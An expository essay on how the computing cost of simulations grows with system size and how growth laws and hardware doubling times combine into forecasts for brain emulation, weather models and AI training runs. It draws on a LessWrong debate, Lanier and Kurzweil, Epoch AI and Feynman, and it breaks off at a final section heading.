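# How the cost of simulating a system grows with its size, and what this means for forecasts based on computing power

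## The dispute, and the ideas needed to judge it

A computer simulation follows a system through time by calculating how its parts change from one moment to the next. The parts may be particles, blocks of air in a weather model, or nerve cells. Larger systems take more calculation, but how much more depends on the system and the method. In some simulations, doubling the size of the system doubles the calculation, while in others adding a single part is enough to double it. This matters for a common kind of forecast, in which the forecaster estimates the computing power a task needs, assumes a rate at which computers improve, and works out the year in which they will be fast enough. People have made such forecasts about artificial intelligence and about brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

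Two commenters on the web forum LessWrong disagreed about this step in a thread called *how safe are uploads*. The thread dates from January 2011 or later, since one comment links to a blog post of that month. Its opening post asks whether emulated people ("uploads") would be a safer route than an AI designed from scratch. One commenter, here the doubter, objects that emulation is much further off than it looks. IBM's SyNAPSE project could simulate large networks of units that behave roughly like neurons, but the doubter estimates that it was a factor of 100,000 short of simulating as many units as a human brain has neurons in real time. If the simulation must also include the physical interactions in the brain, the doubter says, "the problem grows exponentially". In the hardest case, every neuron affects every other through electric fields, and the doubter asks what the factorial of the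 number of neurons would be. Someone calculates that for 10^11 neurons it is roughly a 1 followed by a trillion zeros.

Another commenter, here the optimist, rejects this. The optimist argues that, under current physics, the time needed to simulate a brain is probably the number of neurons multiplied by the time needed to simulate one neuron in sufficient detail, and that "Nature never deals with complexities like" the factorial. The doubter replies that simulation time does not grow linearly with the number of planets, and sees no reason why it should for neurons. Moving a brain onto an ordinary computer, where a processor fetches its data from a separate memory, may also add overhead that the brain itself does not have. Even if computers keep improving at the pace of Moore's law, the doubter expects a wait of a century to millennia, unless engineers learn to build a brain directly at the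 nanometre scale.

### Growth laws and doublings

The system size, n, is the number of parts that a simulation represents. In the LessWrong exchange, these parts are neurons. The cost is the number of elementary operations needed to simulate a given stretch of time or, where memory is the scarce resource, the amount of memory needed. A growth law is the formula that relates cost to n, and four kinds matter here.

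Linear cost is proportional to the system's size, n, so doubling the size doubles the cost. Polynomial cost is proportional to a fixed power of n, such as n squared or n cubed, and linear cost is the case where the power is one. Exponential cost is multiplied by a fixed factor each time a fixed number of parts is added. The standard example is 2 to the power n, where each added part doubles the cost. Factorial cost grows even faster. The factorial of n, written n!, is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n, which is also the number of ways to arrange n things in a row. If the cost is factorial, adding the hundredth part multiplies it by 100.

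| Growth law | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: n | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Polynomial: n² | 100 | 400 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Polynomial: n³ | 1,000 | 8,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Exponential: 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 10^15 | about 10^30 |
| Factorial: n! | about 3.6 million | about 2 × 10^18 | about 3 × 10^64 | about 9 × 10^157 |

For a system with ten parts, the cubic and exponential laws give almost the same amount of computation. For a system with a hundred parts, the amounts differ by a factor of about 10^24.

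The important quantity for hardware is the doubling time, which is how long available computing power takes to double. Moore's law began as the engineer Gordon Moore's observation in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace. In 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years. Forecasters often use the name more loosely for any steady doubling of computing power, which no law of physics guarantees.

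The base-2 logarithm of a number counts the doublings needed to reach it from 1, which is three for 8, about ten for a thousand and about twenty for a million. If a simulation needs a thousand times more computing power than anyone has, available computing power must double about ten times, and the wait is about ten times as long as one doubling takes. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to the number of parts, n, then going from 10 parts to 100 requires ten times as much, or about 3.3 doublings. The same increase in parts requires about 6.6 doublings if the computing power needed grows as n squared, exactly 90 if it grows as 2 to the power n, and about 503 if it grows as n factorial.

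The same arithmetic gives the reachable size, which is the largest system that the computing power available at a given date can simulate. If the computation required grows in proportion to the number of parts, n, each doubling of computing power doubles the reachable size. If it grows as n squared, each doubling increases the reachable size by about 41 per cent. If it grows as 2 to the power n, each doubling adds one part, however many parts the system already has.

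### What each claim would have to mean

With these terms in hand, the optimist and the doubter turn out to contradict each other less than they supposed.

The optimist's formula is a linear growth law. It holds if simulating one neuron takes the same amount of computation however many other neurons there are, but it puts no limit on that amount. "Sufficient detail" might mean a few numbers per neuron or the movements of its molecules, and the computation required could differ by many orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, a century contains 50 doublings, enough to make up a shortfall of about 10^15. The doubter began from a shortfall of 10^5, so if a realistic neuron took ten billion times as much computation as one of IBM's simplified units, the wait would be a century even with a linear growth law. To refute the doubter's estimate of a century, the optimist must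 also argue that an adequate model of a neuron takes little computation.

The doubter's case has the opposite problem, since its dates are far too early for the growth law it assumes. If the computation needed doubled with every neuron, simulating 10^11 neurons would require about 10^11 doublings of computing power, or some 200 billion years at one doubling every two years. With factorial growth, the wait would be about seven trillion years. A wait of a century to a few millennia makes sense only if the computation needed grows much more slowly, or if "exponentially" loosely means "a great deal".

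Even in the hardest case, where every neuron affects every other, the work grows polynomially, not factorially. The simulation has to compute every pair, and n neurons form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to half of n squared. People often casually call this growth exponential. For 10^11 neurons it comes to about 5 × 10^21 pairs. The planets also all pull on one another, so the work of the plain method, adding up every pull, grows quadratically. This makes them a fair counterexample to a universal linear law, but it doesn't support an exponential one. If one pair takes about as much computation as one of the simplified neurons, the all-pairs simulation needs about 36 more doublings than the linear one. Adding the 17 doublings for the original shortfall makes the wait a little over a century, which is the lower end of the doubter's range.

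The optimist is wrong about the kind of growth only if each added neuron multiplies the computation required. This could happen if the simulation had to cover more than one course of events. If each neuron is either firing or silent, n neurons have 2 to the power n possible patterns, and a program that examines them all needs exponentially many steps. Brain emulation requires only a single-run simulation, which follows one course of events from one starting state and passes through these patterns one at a time. The computation could also grow exponentially because of quantum mechanics. A qubit is the two-state unit of a quantum computer, and an exact description of n qubits in general takes 2 to the power n numbers. The qubits evolve on their own, but an ordinary computer that tracks them exactly has to handle all those numbers.

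The optimist's claim about nature therefore fails as a general principle, and the doubter is right that simulating a process on a computer can take far more resources than the process itself. But the doubter is wrong about the cause. Updating neurons one after another on an ordinary processor is slower than updating them all at once, as the brain does, and moving data to and from memory slows it further, but these overheads are polynomial. An exponential penalty would require the brain's behaviour to depend on quantum states shared among very many parts, a question left to the section on brain emulation.

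Other commenters also challenged the doubter about hardware, objecting that transistors can only become so small and that the capital cost had been rising exponentially. The doubter agreed that Moore's law would not last for centuries and called it a probable upper bound on later progress. A slower trend would lengthen the wait under every growth law, so it does not help to decide between them.

### Lanier's file index and Kurzweil's reply

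Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, had made a more general version of the doubter's argument about a decade earlier in *One Half a Manifesto*, which Edge published in September 2000. The following July, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's website ran parts of it as *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2001). Lanier thought Moore's law had made researchers complacent. He wrote that processing power grows impressively, but so do the problems that processors have to solve.

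His example for non-technical readers was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching by content. Ten years earlier, the indexing had taken about an hour. His new laptop was faster and had more capacity in every respect, but he had to leave the program running overnight. He gave several reasons. Internal overhead often grows faster than linearly, so a problem twice as large usually takes much more than twice as long. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the interfaces that carry data to and from the disks. And large programs fill up with old code whose pieces do not quite fit together, which wastes time and effort.

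Kurzweil (2001) replied to Lanier at length in *One Half of an Argument*. Lanier had also complained that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil attributed this to users, who keep asking for more functions, and argued that faster hardware would soon remove the delays if users were willing to keep their software's functions fixed. He conceded that software improves more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the computing power that a given sum buys doubles about every year.

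The remark about freezing is correct under any growth law, including an exponential one, because a task of fixed size needs a fixed amount of computation, and each doubling of computing power halves the wait. But it doesn't answer Lanier, whose point was that the tasks do not stay the same size. It fits brain emulation better, because the size of a human brain is fixed. The growth law matters there mainly because people have simulated small networks and must estimate from them how much computation the full number of neurons would need.

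Lanier had written that surprisingly few essential algorithms scale at a merely linear rate. Kurzweil answered that the brain does its work in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, and that engineers can observe its massively parallel methods and replicate them. This argument is close to the LessWrong optimist's appeal to nature and has a similar gap. The brain's existence proves that some physical device can do the job with a practical amount of resources, but it doesn't show how much a different device would need. Kurzweil himself counts 100 trillion connections in the brain. If a circuit ten million times faster can stand in for ten million of them, the machine still needs ten million such circuits, all running at once. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware for this by 2020, with the software following around 2030.

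Lanier reported no disk sizes, so using his file index to test a growth law requires some assumptions. If "overnight" means eight hours, the later run took eight times as long as the earlier one. If processors doubled in speed every two years, they became 32 times faster in ten years, so the later run did 256 times as much work. Laptop disks held tens of megabytes around 1990 and several gigabytes around 2000, so the amount of data could easily have grown 256-fold, and linear cost would then fully explain the longer run. At Kurzweil's faster pace of one doubling a year, processors became 1,024 times faster and the work grew 8,192-fold. With the same 256-fold growth in data, the cost must rise with roughly the power 1.6 of the size, which is the worse-than-linear overhead that Lanier described.

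The disk interface is a third possible explanation, and it doesn't require a steep growth law either. If the disk holds 256 times as much and the interface is 32 times faster, reading the whole disk takes eight times as long, however fast the processor is. Reading time grows linearly with the amount of data, and the delay comes from the interface because its speed has grown the least. A forecast of indexing time based on processor speed alone would therefore have been wrong. A forecast has to use the hardware trend for whichever resource limits the simulation.

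Work that grows exponentially with size, on the other hand, does not fit the story. If the work had doubled with every file added, thirteen new files would have used up the 8,192-fold increase. Lanier never claimed that the work grew this way, although he wrote that many problems have overheads that "scale even more steeply than Moore's Law", which is easy to misread as that claim. Moore's law describes growth per year and an algorithm's overhead describes growth per unit of size, so the two can be compared only once we know how fast the size grows. Lanier's data grew exponentially over time because disks did, so work proportional to the size raised to any power above one would outrun a processor that improved at the same rate as the disk.

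## From a growth law and a hardware trend to a date

Mark Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, explained the appeal of such forecasts in an essay for the National Research Council's *Computer Science* (2004). With computer performance doubling every two years, he wrote, researchers and product designers could ask when an idea would become practical rather than whether it would. He made an exception for problems whose running time grows exponentially. A little algebra gives the date for each growth law and shows that Hill's exception is less clear-cut than it sounds.

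### The formulas

Suppose that simulating n₀ parts takes all the computing power available today, and that this power doubles every T years. After t years, a run of the same length can contain 2^(t/T) times as many operations. The largest system that can be simulated then has n parts, where simulating n parts takes 2^(t/T) times as many operations as simulating n₀.

If computing power doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. If the cost of simulating a system of size n is proportional to n^k, the reachable size grows by the k-th root of that factor, 2^(t/(kT)). It doubles every kT years, which is T years for a linear cost, 2T for a quadratic cost and 3T for a cubic one. If the cost is instead proportional to 2^(n/a), it doubles whenever n increases by a, so each doubling of computing power increases the reachable size by a. Setting the reachable size equal to a target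 size N and solving for t gives the number of years until a system of that size can be simulated.

| Growth law | Reachable size after t years | Years until size N |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: n | n₀ × 2^(t/T) | T × log₂(N/n₀) |
| Polynomial: n^k | n₀ × 2^(t/(kT)) | kT × log₂(N/n₀) |
| Exponential: 2^(n/a) | n₀ + a × t/T | T × (N − n₀)/a |

If cost grows polynomially with system size, the wait depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the target size to the present size. If cost grows exponentially instead, the wait depends on the difference between the two sizes, which is usually far larger than that logarithm.

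Dasgupta, Papadimitriou and Vazirani (2007) apply this reasoning to Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true, in *The story of Sissa and Moore*, a passage in their textbook *Algorithms*. They consider a method whose running time grows as 2^n for n variables, and assume that computer speed doubles every 18 months. In an hour, the method could have solved problems with 25 variables in 1975, 31 in 1985, 38 in 1995 and about 45 when they wrote. Over a decade at the same pace, the problem size that can be solved in a fixed time grows by a factor of about 100 for a linear method and about 10 for a quadratic one, and more than doubles even for a method whose running time grows as n^6. They conclude that faster hardware is a reason to look for efficient algorithms, because extra speed does so little to increase the size of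 problem an exponential algorithm can solve.

A constant that multiplies the whole cost does not change these rates of progress. The course text *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* illustrates this with a new machine ten times faster than the old one. In an hour, a program that needs 10n operations can process 1,000 items on the old machine and 10,000 on the new one. A program that needs 20n operations can process only half as many on either machine, but its limit also grows tenfold, from 500 items to 5,000. With 2n² operations the limit rises from 70 items to 223, and with 2^n it rises from 13 to 16. If the old machine could process 1,000 items with the 2^n program, the new one could process 1,003. The constant a in the formula above does change the rates because it is part of the exponent.

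### A thousand parts now, a million wanted

Suppose computers can simulate 1,000 parts today, the target is a million, and T, the time computing power takes to double, is two years. The target is 1,000 times the present size, or just under ten doublings. The wait is about 20 years if the computation needed grows linearly with size, about 40 if it grows quadratically, and about 60 if it grows cubically.

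If the cost grows exponentially, the wait depends strongly on a. If each added part doubles the cost, simulating the 999,000 missing parts requires 999,000 doublings of computing power, which would take about 2 million years. If the cost doubles with every 1,000 added parts, the wait is about 2,000 years. If it doubles with every 100,000, the wait is ten doublings, or about 20 years, the same as for a linear cost.

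All three costs are strictly exponential, yet the longest wait is 100,000 times the shortest. Someone who knows that a cost is exponential but doesn't know the constant in the exponent cannot put even a rough date on the target, and may be wrong to call it unreachable. In this example, an exponential cost is lower than a cubic one once *a* exceeds about 33,000.

A large a only postpones the difficulty. Going from a million parts to a billion takes another 20 years at linear cost. If the cost doubles with every 100,000 parts, the same step takes almost 10,000 doublings of computing power, or about 20,000 years. When the target size N is much larger than the present size, reaching it takes roughly N/a doublings, so an exponential cost is manageable only if N is at most a few tens of times a.

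The formula 2^(n/a) also understates how fast the cost grows for small systems. With a at 100,000, going from 1,000 parts to 2,000 would raise the cost by less than 1 per cent, although a program normally has to do some work for every part. A more realistic law would be n × 2^(n/100,000). The wait is then about 40 years, because the thousandfold increase in parts takes ten doublings of computing power and the exponential factor takes ten more.

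Computer scientists sometimes use "exponential" even more broadly. Garey and Johnson (1979), in *Computers and Intractability*, call an algorithm exponential if no polynomial bounds its running time. They note that this definition includes functions such as n^(log n), which people don't normally regard as exponential. Under n^(log n) growth, with the logarithm to base 2, the million-part simulation is about 600 years away. That is too far off to help with planning, but the wait under 2^n is more than 3,000 times as long.

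### A budget of doublings

These waits assume that computing power keeps doubling for as long as the formula requires. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Dasgupta and colleagues expected computer speeds to stop doubling at the rate it describes within a decade or two of their book. If the trend is going to end, it is safer to estimate how many doublings remain and work out how much larger a system they would let us simulate.

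Twenty further doublings multiply computing power by about a million. This lets a system of 1,000 parts grow about a million times larger at linear cost, to a billion parts; a thousand times larger at quadratic cost, to a million; and a hundred times larger at cubic cost, to 100,000. If each added part doubles the cost, the system can grow by only 20 parts, to 1,020. The target of a million parts is therefore easily within reach at linear cost and only just within reach at quadratic cost. At cubic cost it requires 30 doublings, so this trend never reaches it, and the earlier answer of 60 years was wrong. By contrast, the target is within reach at an exponential cost that doubles with every 100,000 parts, because 20 doublings then add two million parts.

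A budget also separates two uncertainties that a date combines. Whether the target is reachable depends on the number of doublings left, while T affects only how soon those doublings arrive. A forecaster who is unsure of the pace may still be able to say that ten more doublings are likely and a thousand are not.

The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much computation a civilisation can ever do. The physicists Krauss and Starkman calculate this limit in *Universal Limits on Computation*. Distant matter eventually recedes beyond reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. The expansion also leaves a low background temperature, below which no computer can cool itself without continually using energy, and this sets a minimum energy for processing each bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits over the whole future.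 Krauss and Starkman infer that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years.

At one doubling every 18 months, the cosmological limit of 600 years allows 400 doublings. The "2,000 years" and "2 million years" in the worked example stood for 999 and 999,000 doublings, both more than 400, so neither is a real date. To reach a million parts within 400 doublings, each doubling would have to add at least about 2,500 parts. Engineering and economic limits will presumably end the trend long before then, but the cosmological limit is useful because no improvement in chip design can raise it.

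### How errors move the date

In practice, a forecaster knows none of the inputs exactly, so the table below repeats the worked example, changing one assumption at a time. It shows the waits in years. The last column assumes that the target run needs ten times as much computing power as the growth law predicts, perhaps because the forecaster overlooked an overhead.

| Growth law | As assumed | T is 3 years, not 2 | Target is 2 million parts | Present size is 500 parts | Target run needs 10 times the power |
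|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 20 | 30 | 22 | 22 | 27 |
| n² | 40 | 60 | 44 | 44 | 47 |
| n³ | 60 | 90 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 2^(n/100,000) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 27 |
| 2^(n/1,000) | 1,998 | 2,997 | 3,998 | 1,999 | 2,005 |
| 2^n | 2 million | 3 million | 4 million | 2 million | 2 million |

Each wait is proportional to T, so an error in T shifts the longest waits by the most years. Plausible values of T vary considerably. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, doubling about every nine months. At that pace, the linear forecast falls from 20 years to 7.5, and the cubic one from 60 years to about 23.

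The power k also multiplies the wait. In the example, each extra unit of k adds 20 years, so a forecaster who takes k to be 2 when it is 2.3 predicts a date six years too early. If the target were a million times the present size, the same mistake would make the date 12 years too early, because k multiplies the number of doublings in size. In an exponential law, the wait is inversely proportional to a, so an estimate of a that is double the true value halves the predicted wait.

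By comparison, mistakes about the starting point matter little. If computers can in fact handle only 500 parts today, the forecast date is two years later under a linear law, four years later under a quadratic one and six years later under a cubic one. It is only about four days later if the cost doubles with every 100,000 parts. Doubling the target adds no more delay than this under polynomial laws, but it roughly doubles the wait under exponential ones.

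An error in the required computing power, unlike an error in the number of parts, shifts the date by the same amount under every growth law. A tenfold error shifts it by about 3.3 doublings, or a little under seven years when T is two. Forecasters can therefore disagree enormously about the required computing power and still produce similar dates. If the LessWrong doubter's hardware shortfall had been a factor of a million instead of 100,000, the linear forecast would have moved by less than seven years. If two forecasts of the same task are centuries apart, the forecasters probably disagree about something else, such as the growth law or the future of the hardware trend.

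### When hardware growth slows

Hardware growth may well slow before it stops. Hill expected the doubling time for conventional chips to lengthen and the doubling to halt eventually, as components approach the size of atoms. He reported that the doubling time for memory chips had already moved from 18 months towards two years, partly because of the rising cost of chip factories. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, compares the limit to a wall that is soft at first and becomes harder, and cautiously bets on another 20 years of high but gradually slowing growth.

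When growth in computing power slows, later doublings take longer, so the forecasts that need the most doublings are delayed the most. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years and each one after it takes 10 per cent longer than the last. Ten doublings then take 32 years instead of 20, 20 doublings take 115 years instead of 40, and 30 doublings take 329 years instead of 60. The same slowdown therefore delays a linear forecast that needs 10 doublings by 12 years, and the corresponding cubic forecast, which needs 30, by 269 years.

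Computing power could also stop growing exponentially. If it instead rose by today's total every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 999 steps. Even a simulation with linear cost would then need about 2,000 years to reach a million parts. That is the same time a simulation whose cost doubles with every 1,000 parts needs when hardware doubles every two years. With a cubic cost, the wait would be about 2 billion years. The short waits for polynomial costs therefore depend on the exponential hardware trend as much as on the growth law.

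A forecast for AI hardware shows how a modest slowdown affects a nearer date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* starts from OpenAI's stock of computing hardware, then worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. But larger projects take longer to plan and build. A company can rent a few chips almost at once, while a very large data centre takes years and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, which would delay the trillion-dollar cluster to around 2035. It notes that the effect could be smaller, for instance if political pressure speeds up construction.

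### When waiting beats starting now

So far a simulation has counted as reachable only if it takes no longer than today's runs. Someone willing to wait longer for the result could start a larger simulation now, but someone who starts later on a faster machine might finish first. In December 1999, five researchers at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory published a paper working out when this happens.

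*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues) assumes that the computing speed a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. A job that would take W months on a machine bought today takes W × 2^(−s/18) months on one bought s months from now, so it finishes s + W × 2^(−s/18) months from now. Waiting delays the start but shortens the run. The run shortens fastest at the beginning of the wait, by W × (ln 2)/18 months per month waited, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Waiting therefore makes the job finish sooner only if this rate is greater than one, which requires W to be more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

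Any job that would take less than 26 months should therefore start now. For a longer job, the best time to buy hardware is when the job would take 26 months, which is 26 × ln(W/26) months from now, where W is its running time in months on today's hardware. Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months today. After a year's wait, it would take 26 months on new hardware, so the result would arrive about three months sooner than if the run had started at once.

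In *Simulations*, the Cambridge chemist Frenkel (2012) reaches the same threshold for physical simulations, which he expresses as 2.17 years. He describes a race between a group that starts on the best computer available and a competitor that waits for a faster one, and concludes that it is not worth buying a computer for a calculation that will take several years. Frenkel admits that the argument is very oversimplified, partly because it assumes the first group cannot upgrade its machine during the run. But the speed of progress he assumes was realistic for the time. *Computational Asteroseismology*, an account of research on pulsating stars, describes a parallel computer whose builders saw processor speeds quadruple soon after they finished it.

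For any doubling time T, the threshold is T/ln 2, or about 1.44 times T, which is 2.9 years when T is two years. If the 1,000-part simulation in the worked example takes a year to run today, a million-part simulation at linear cost would take 1,000 years on the same machine. Waiting until the larger simulation takes one year to run would give a result after about 21 years. The best plan is to wait 17 years and run it for 2.9 years, which gives a result just before year 20. That is only about a year sooner, and an ordinary error in T or k would move the date by much more. If hardware growth slows and T rises to four years, the threshold rises to 5.8 years, and once hardware stops improving, there is no reason to wait.

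AI developers face a similar choice when they train a large model, which can occupy a computing cluster for months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting later means better hardware but less time to use it, and the best length for the run is again T/ln 2, or about 3.6 years with hardware price-performance doubling every 2.46 years. A run that starts later can also use newer training methods, which cuts the figure to 1.2 years. The result applies to developers who buy their chips. Those who rent a small share of a provider's capacity have reason to wait until shortly before the deadline and then use many chips at once.

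Epoch AI later reduced the limit to 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2, using more recent growth rates that included a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. It is less certain that developers plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post, tests the model. One commenter on the post says developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying a release. The commenter still expects an upper limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

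## Working out how the cost grows

A forecaster can often find the growth law of a simulation before anyone runs it, by counting the operations it will need. The count begins with the question that the simulation has to answer, because the question settles how many courses of events the program must follow. For a single-run simulation, the cost is a product of four numbers:

cost = state variables × interactions per variable × time steps × operations per interaction

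The state variables are the numbers that describe the system at one moment, such as the position and velocity of every particle. The interactions per variable are the other values the program must look up to update one variable. To get a growth law, the forecaster checks whether each factor changes as the system grows. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, used this kind of count for brain emulation. It chose a level of detail, counted the neurons, synapses or molecules at that level, and multiplied by the computation each one requires.

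If each cell in a row of n cells responds only to its two neighbours, doubling n doubles the number of state variables and leaves the other three factors unchanged, so the cost grows linearly. If every cell responds to every other, the number of interactions per variable also grows with n, and the cost is quadratic. Because a product of polynomial factors is polynomial, the cost of a single run can grow exponentially only if one of the factors does. Anyone who claims an exponential cost should be able to identify that factor.

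### Planets and pairs

The LessWrong doubter's remark about planets is a good first test. The Earth and Mars pull on each other equally hard, so a program needs one calculation for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n bodies, the same count as for neurons that all affect one another. The Sun and its eight planets form 36 pairs. Doubling the number of bodies to 18 gives 153 pairs, a little over four times as many.

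Adding one body to the nine creates nine new pairs, or 25 per cent more work. Adding one to a group of 99 increases the work by only about 2 per cent. If the work grew exponentially, doubling with each added body, both additions would increase it by 100 per cent.

The same count applies to simulations of galaxies. *Cosmological N-Body Simulations*, by Bagla and Padmanabhan, divides such a program into two parts. One moves the particles, at a cost proportional to their number. The other calculates the forces, at a cost proportional to the square of their number if it sums over all pairs. They estimate that a study of how galaxies cluster needs at least 50 million particles, which form about 10^15 pairs at every time step. Cosmologists avoid most of that work with faster methods that treat distant particles in groups or calculate the force on a grid.

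The number of time steps depends on the accuracy required. Bagla and Padmanabhan measured the error by running a simulation forwards and then backwards, and checking how far the particles ended up from where they began. When they cut the largest movement allowed in one step by a factor of 20, the error fell about a hundredfold. By their formula for the step length, this takes about 4.5 times as many steps. The extra accuracy multiplies the cost by a constant but doesn't change how the cost grows with the size of the system, unless larger systems also need shorter steps.

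### One run, every state, or the best state

Now suppose the parts are n switches, each on or off, and each switch changes according to the positions of a few others. One run takes n updates per time step, so a run with 100 switches and 1,000 steps takes 100,000 updates. A machine that performs a billion updates a second finishes this in a ten-thousandth of a second.

An engineer might instead ask whether any arrangement of the switches leads to a dangerous failure. The simplest method is to check all 2^n arrangements. At a billion checks a second, this takes about 13 days for 50 switches and about 40 trillion years for 100. The switches and rules are the same as before, but the time needed now grows exponentially instead of linearly because the question has changed.

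Finding the best arrangement, such as the one with the lowest energy, may also require a search, although many problems have a structure that lets a program discard most candidates without examining them. The hard cases include the NP-complete problems, such as Boolean satisfiability. A program can check a proposed answer to one of these problems in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding an answer. Such a method for any one of them would yield one for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. Aaronson's 2005 survey, *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, notes that the known methods solve some instances quickly and fail badly on others.

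Working back from an outcome to its cause can be just as hard. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram suspects an "almost exponential difference" between running a complex system forwards and finding which starting state, if any, leads to a given behaviour. This conjecture has exceptions. If the rules are reversible and the complete final state is known, a program can run the system backwards with the same amount of computation, as Bagla and Padmanabhan do with their particles. The search becomes large when only part of the outcome is known, because very many final states may then fit, or when the rules lead from different earlier states to the same later one.

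Forecasters can easily confuse simulating a given system with searching for one that behaves in a desired way. Simulating how a given protein folds takes a single run, while finding a protein that folds into a desired shape requires a search among all possible proteins. An estimate of the computation needed for the run doesn't cover the search.

### What "size" means for a weather model

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and treats the air inside each cell as uniform. Halving the spacing between cells in all three directions turns each cell into eight. Meteorologists usually have to halve the time step as well, because the simplest methods become unstable if air or a wave can cross more than about one cell in a step. With eight times as many cells and twice as many steps, the simulation takes 16 times as much computation.

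Whether this is steep growth depends on what the forecaster calls the size.

| What "size" means | Change | Cost multiplied by | Growth law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered, at the same spacing | doubled | 2 | linear |
| Number of cells in the same region | 8 times as many | 16 | power 4/3 |
| Cells along one edge of the region | doubled | 16 | power 4 |
| Days simulated | doubled | 2 | linear |

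All four rows describe the same program, but the claim that "the cost of weather models grows with the fourth power of their size" is correct for the third row and badly wrong for the first. Many modellers refine only the horizontal spacing. Halving it gives four times the cells and twice the steps, so the cost rises eightfold, which corresponds to a power of three.

Assumptions about how computing needs grow with resolution have a large effect on forecast dates. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives the horizontal spacing of the best global forecasting models as about 10 kilometres. Refining every direction tenfold, to reach 1 kilometre, would take 10,000 times as much computing power, or a little over 13 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, that would take about 27 years. Someone who assumed that ten times the resolution needs only ten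 times the computing power would expect it in under seven years.

Wolfram's own use of "exponentially" depends on a similar choice of what to measure growth against. He observes that a program may have to carry out all t steps to find the state of a complex system after t steps, whereas for a simple repetitive pattern it can calculate the answer with an effort proportional to the number of digits in t. The effort of following every step grows exponentially with the number of digits but linearly with the number of steps, which is the measure somebody planning a simulation usually has in mind.

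### Quantum systems

The number of state variables is the factor that can grow exponentially in a single run, and it does so in quantum mechanics. In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) set the rule that a computer may grow only in proportion to the volume of space and time it simulates, not exponentially. Classical physics meets this rule in principle, if space and time are treated as discrete, because what happens at one place depends only on its surroundings in the recent past.

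Randomness seems at first to break the rule, because a full description of the probabilities needs a number for every possible arrangement. If R particles wander at random among N places, there are N^R arrangements. For 20 particles and ten places, that is 10^20 numbers.

Feynman proposed imitating the probabilities without calculating them. The program moves each particle at random with the right odds, which takes only 20 moves per time step in the example. Each run produces one possible history, and the frequency of an outcome over many runs estimates its probability. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so 10,000 runs give a probability to within about one percentage point, however many particles there are. An experimenter studying a random process in nature also has to repeat the experiment. The method fails only for very rare outcomes, since an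 event with a probability of 2^−n occurs about once in 2^n runs.

In quantum mechanics, each arrangement has an amplitude, a number whose squared magnitude gives the probability of observing it. An exact description of n qubits in general requires 2^n amplitudes, one for each arrangement. At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing them takes about 17 gigabytes of memory for 30 qubits and about 18 million gigabytes for 50.

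Sampling doesn't solve the problem here, because amplitudes can be negative or complex. Two routes to the same outcome can cancel each other, so the outcome never occurs even though either route alone would lead to it. A program that follows one randomly chosen route at a time cannot reproduce this cancellation.

Feynman located the difficulty by rewriting the quantum equations to resemble those of ordinary probability as closely as possible. For a single two-state part, his example uses four "probabilities", 0.6, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, for the four combinations of two yes-or-no properties. They add up to 1. An experimenter can measure only sums of these numbers, such as 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and all the measurable sums are positive. The equations for many parts have the same form as those for particles wandering at random, but no machine can take a step with a probability of −0.1. A program can ignore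 the minus signs while sampling and restore them when it adds up the results. The positive and negative contributions then nearly cancel, and in general the number of runs needed to measure the remainder grows exponentially.

He then gave an argument based on an experiment in which an atom emits two photons in opposite directions and two observers test their polarisation. When the observers set their instruments to the same angle, they always get the same result. If each photon carried a fixed list of answers from the start, then at angles 30 degrees apart the results could agree at most two-thirds of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts three-quarters, and experiments confirm it. This rules out any classical machine in which each photon's result depends only on what is nearby. An ordinary computer that holds both photons in one memory can still simulate the experiment with only four amplitudes.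 Readers can easily take the argument for a proof of exponential cost, but the case for that cost rests on the number of amplitudes.

That count gives the computing resources one method needs. Nobody has proved that every method on an ordinary computer must need as many, although most computer scientists expect this to be true for some quantum systems. Physicists know good approximations for many others. Feynman proposed building the computer from quantum parts. He believed that a suitable quantum machine could imitate any quantum system, using a number of parts proportional to the system's size.

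### Chaos and the length of a forecast

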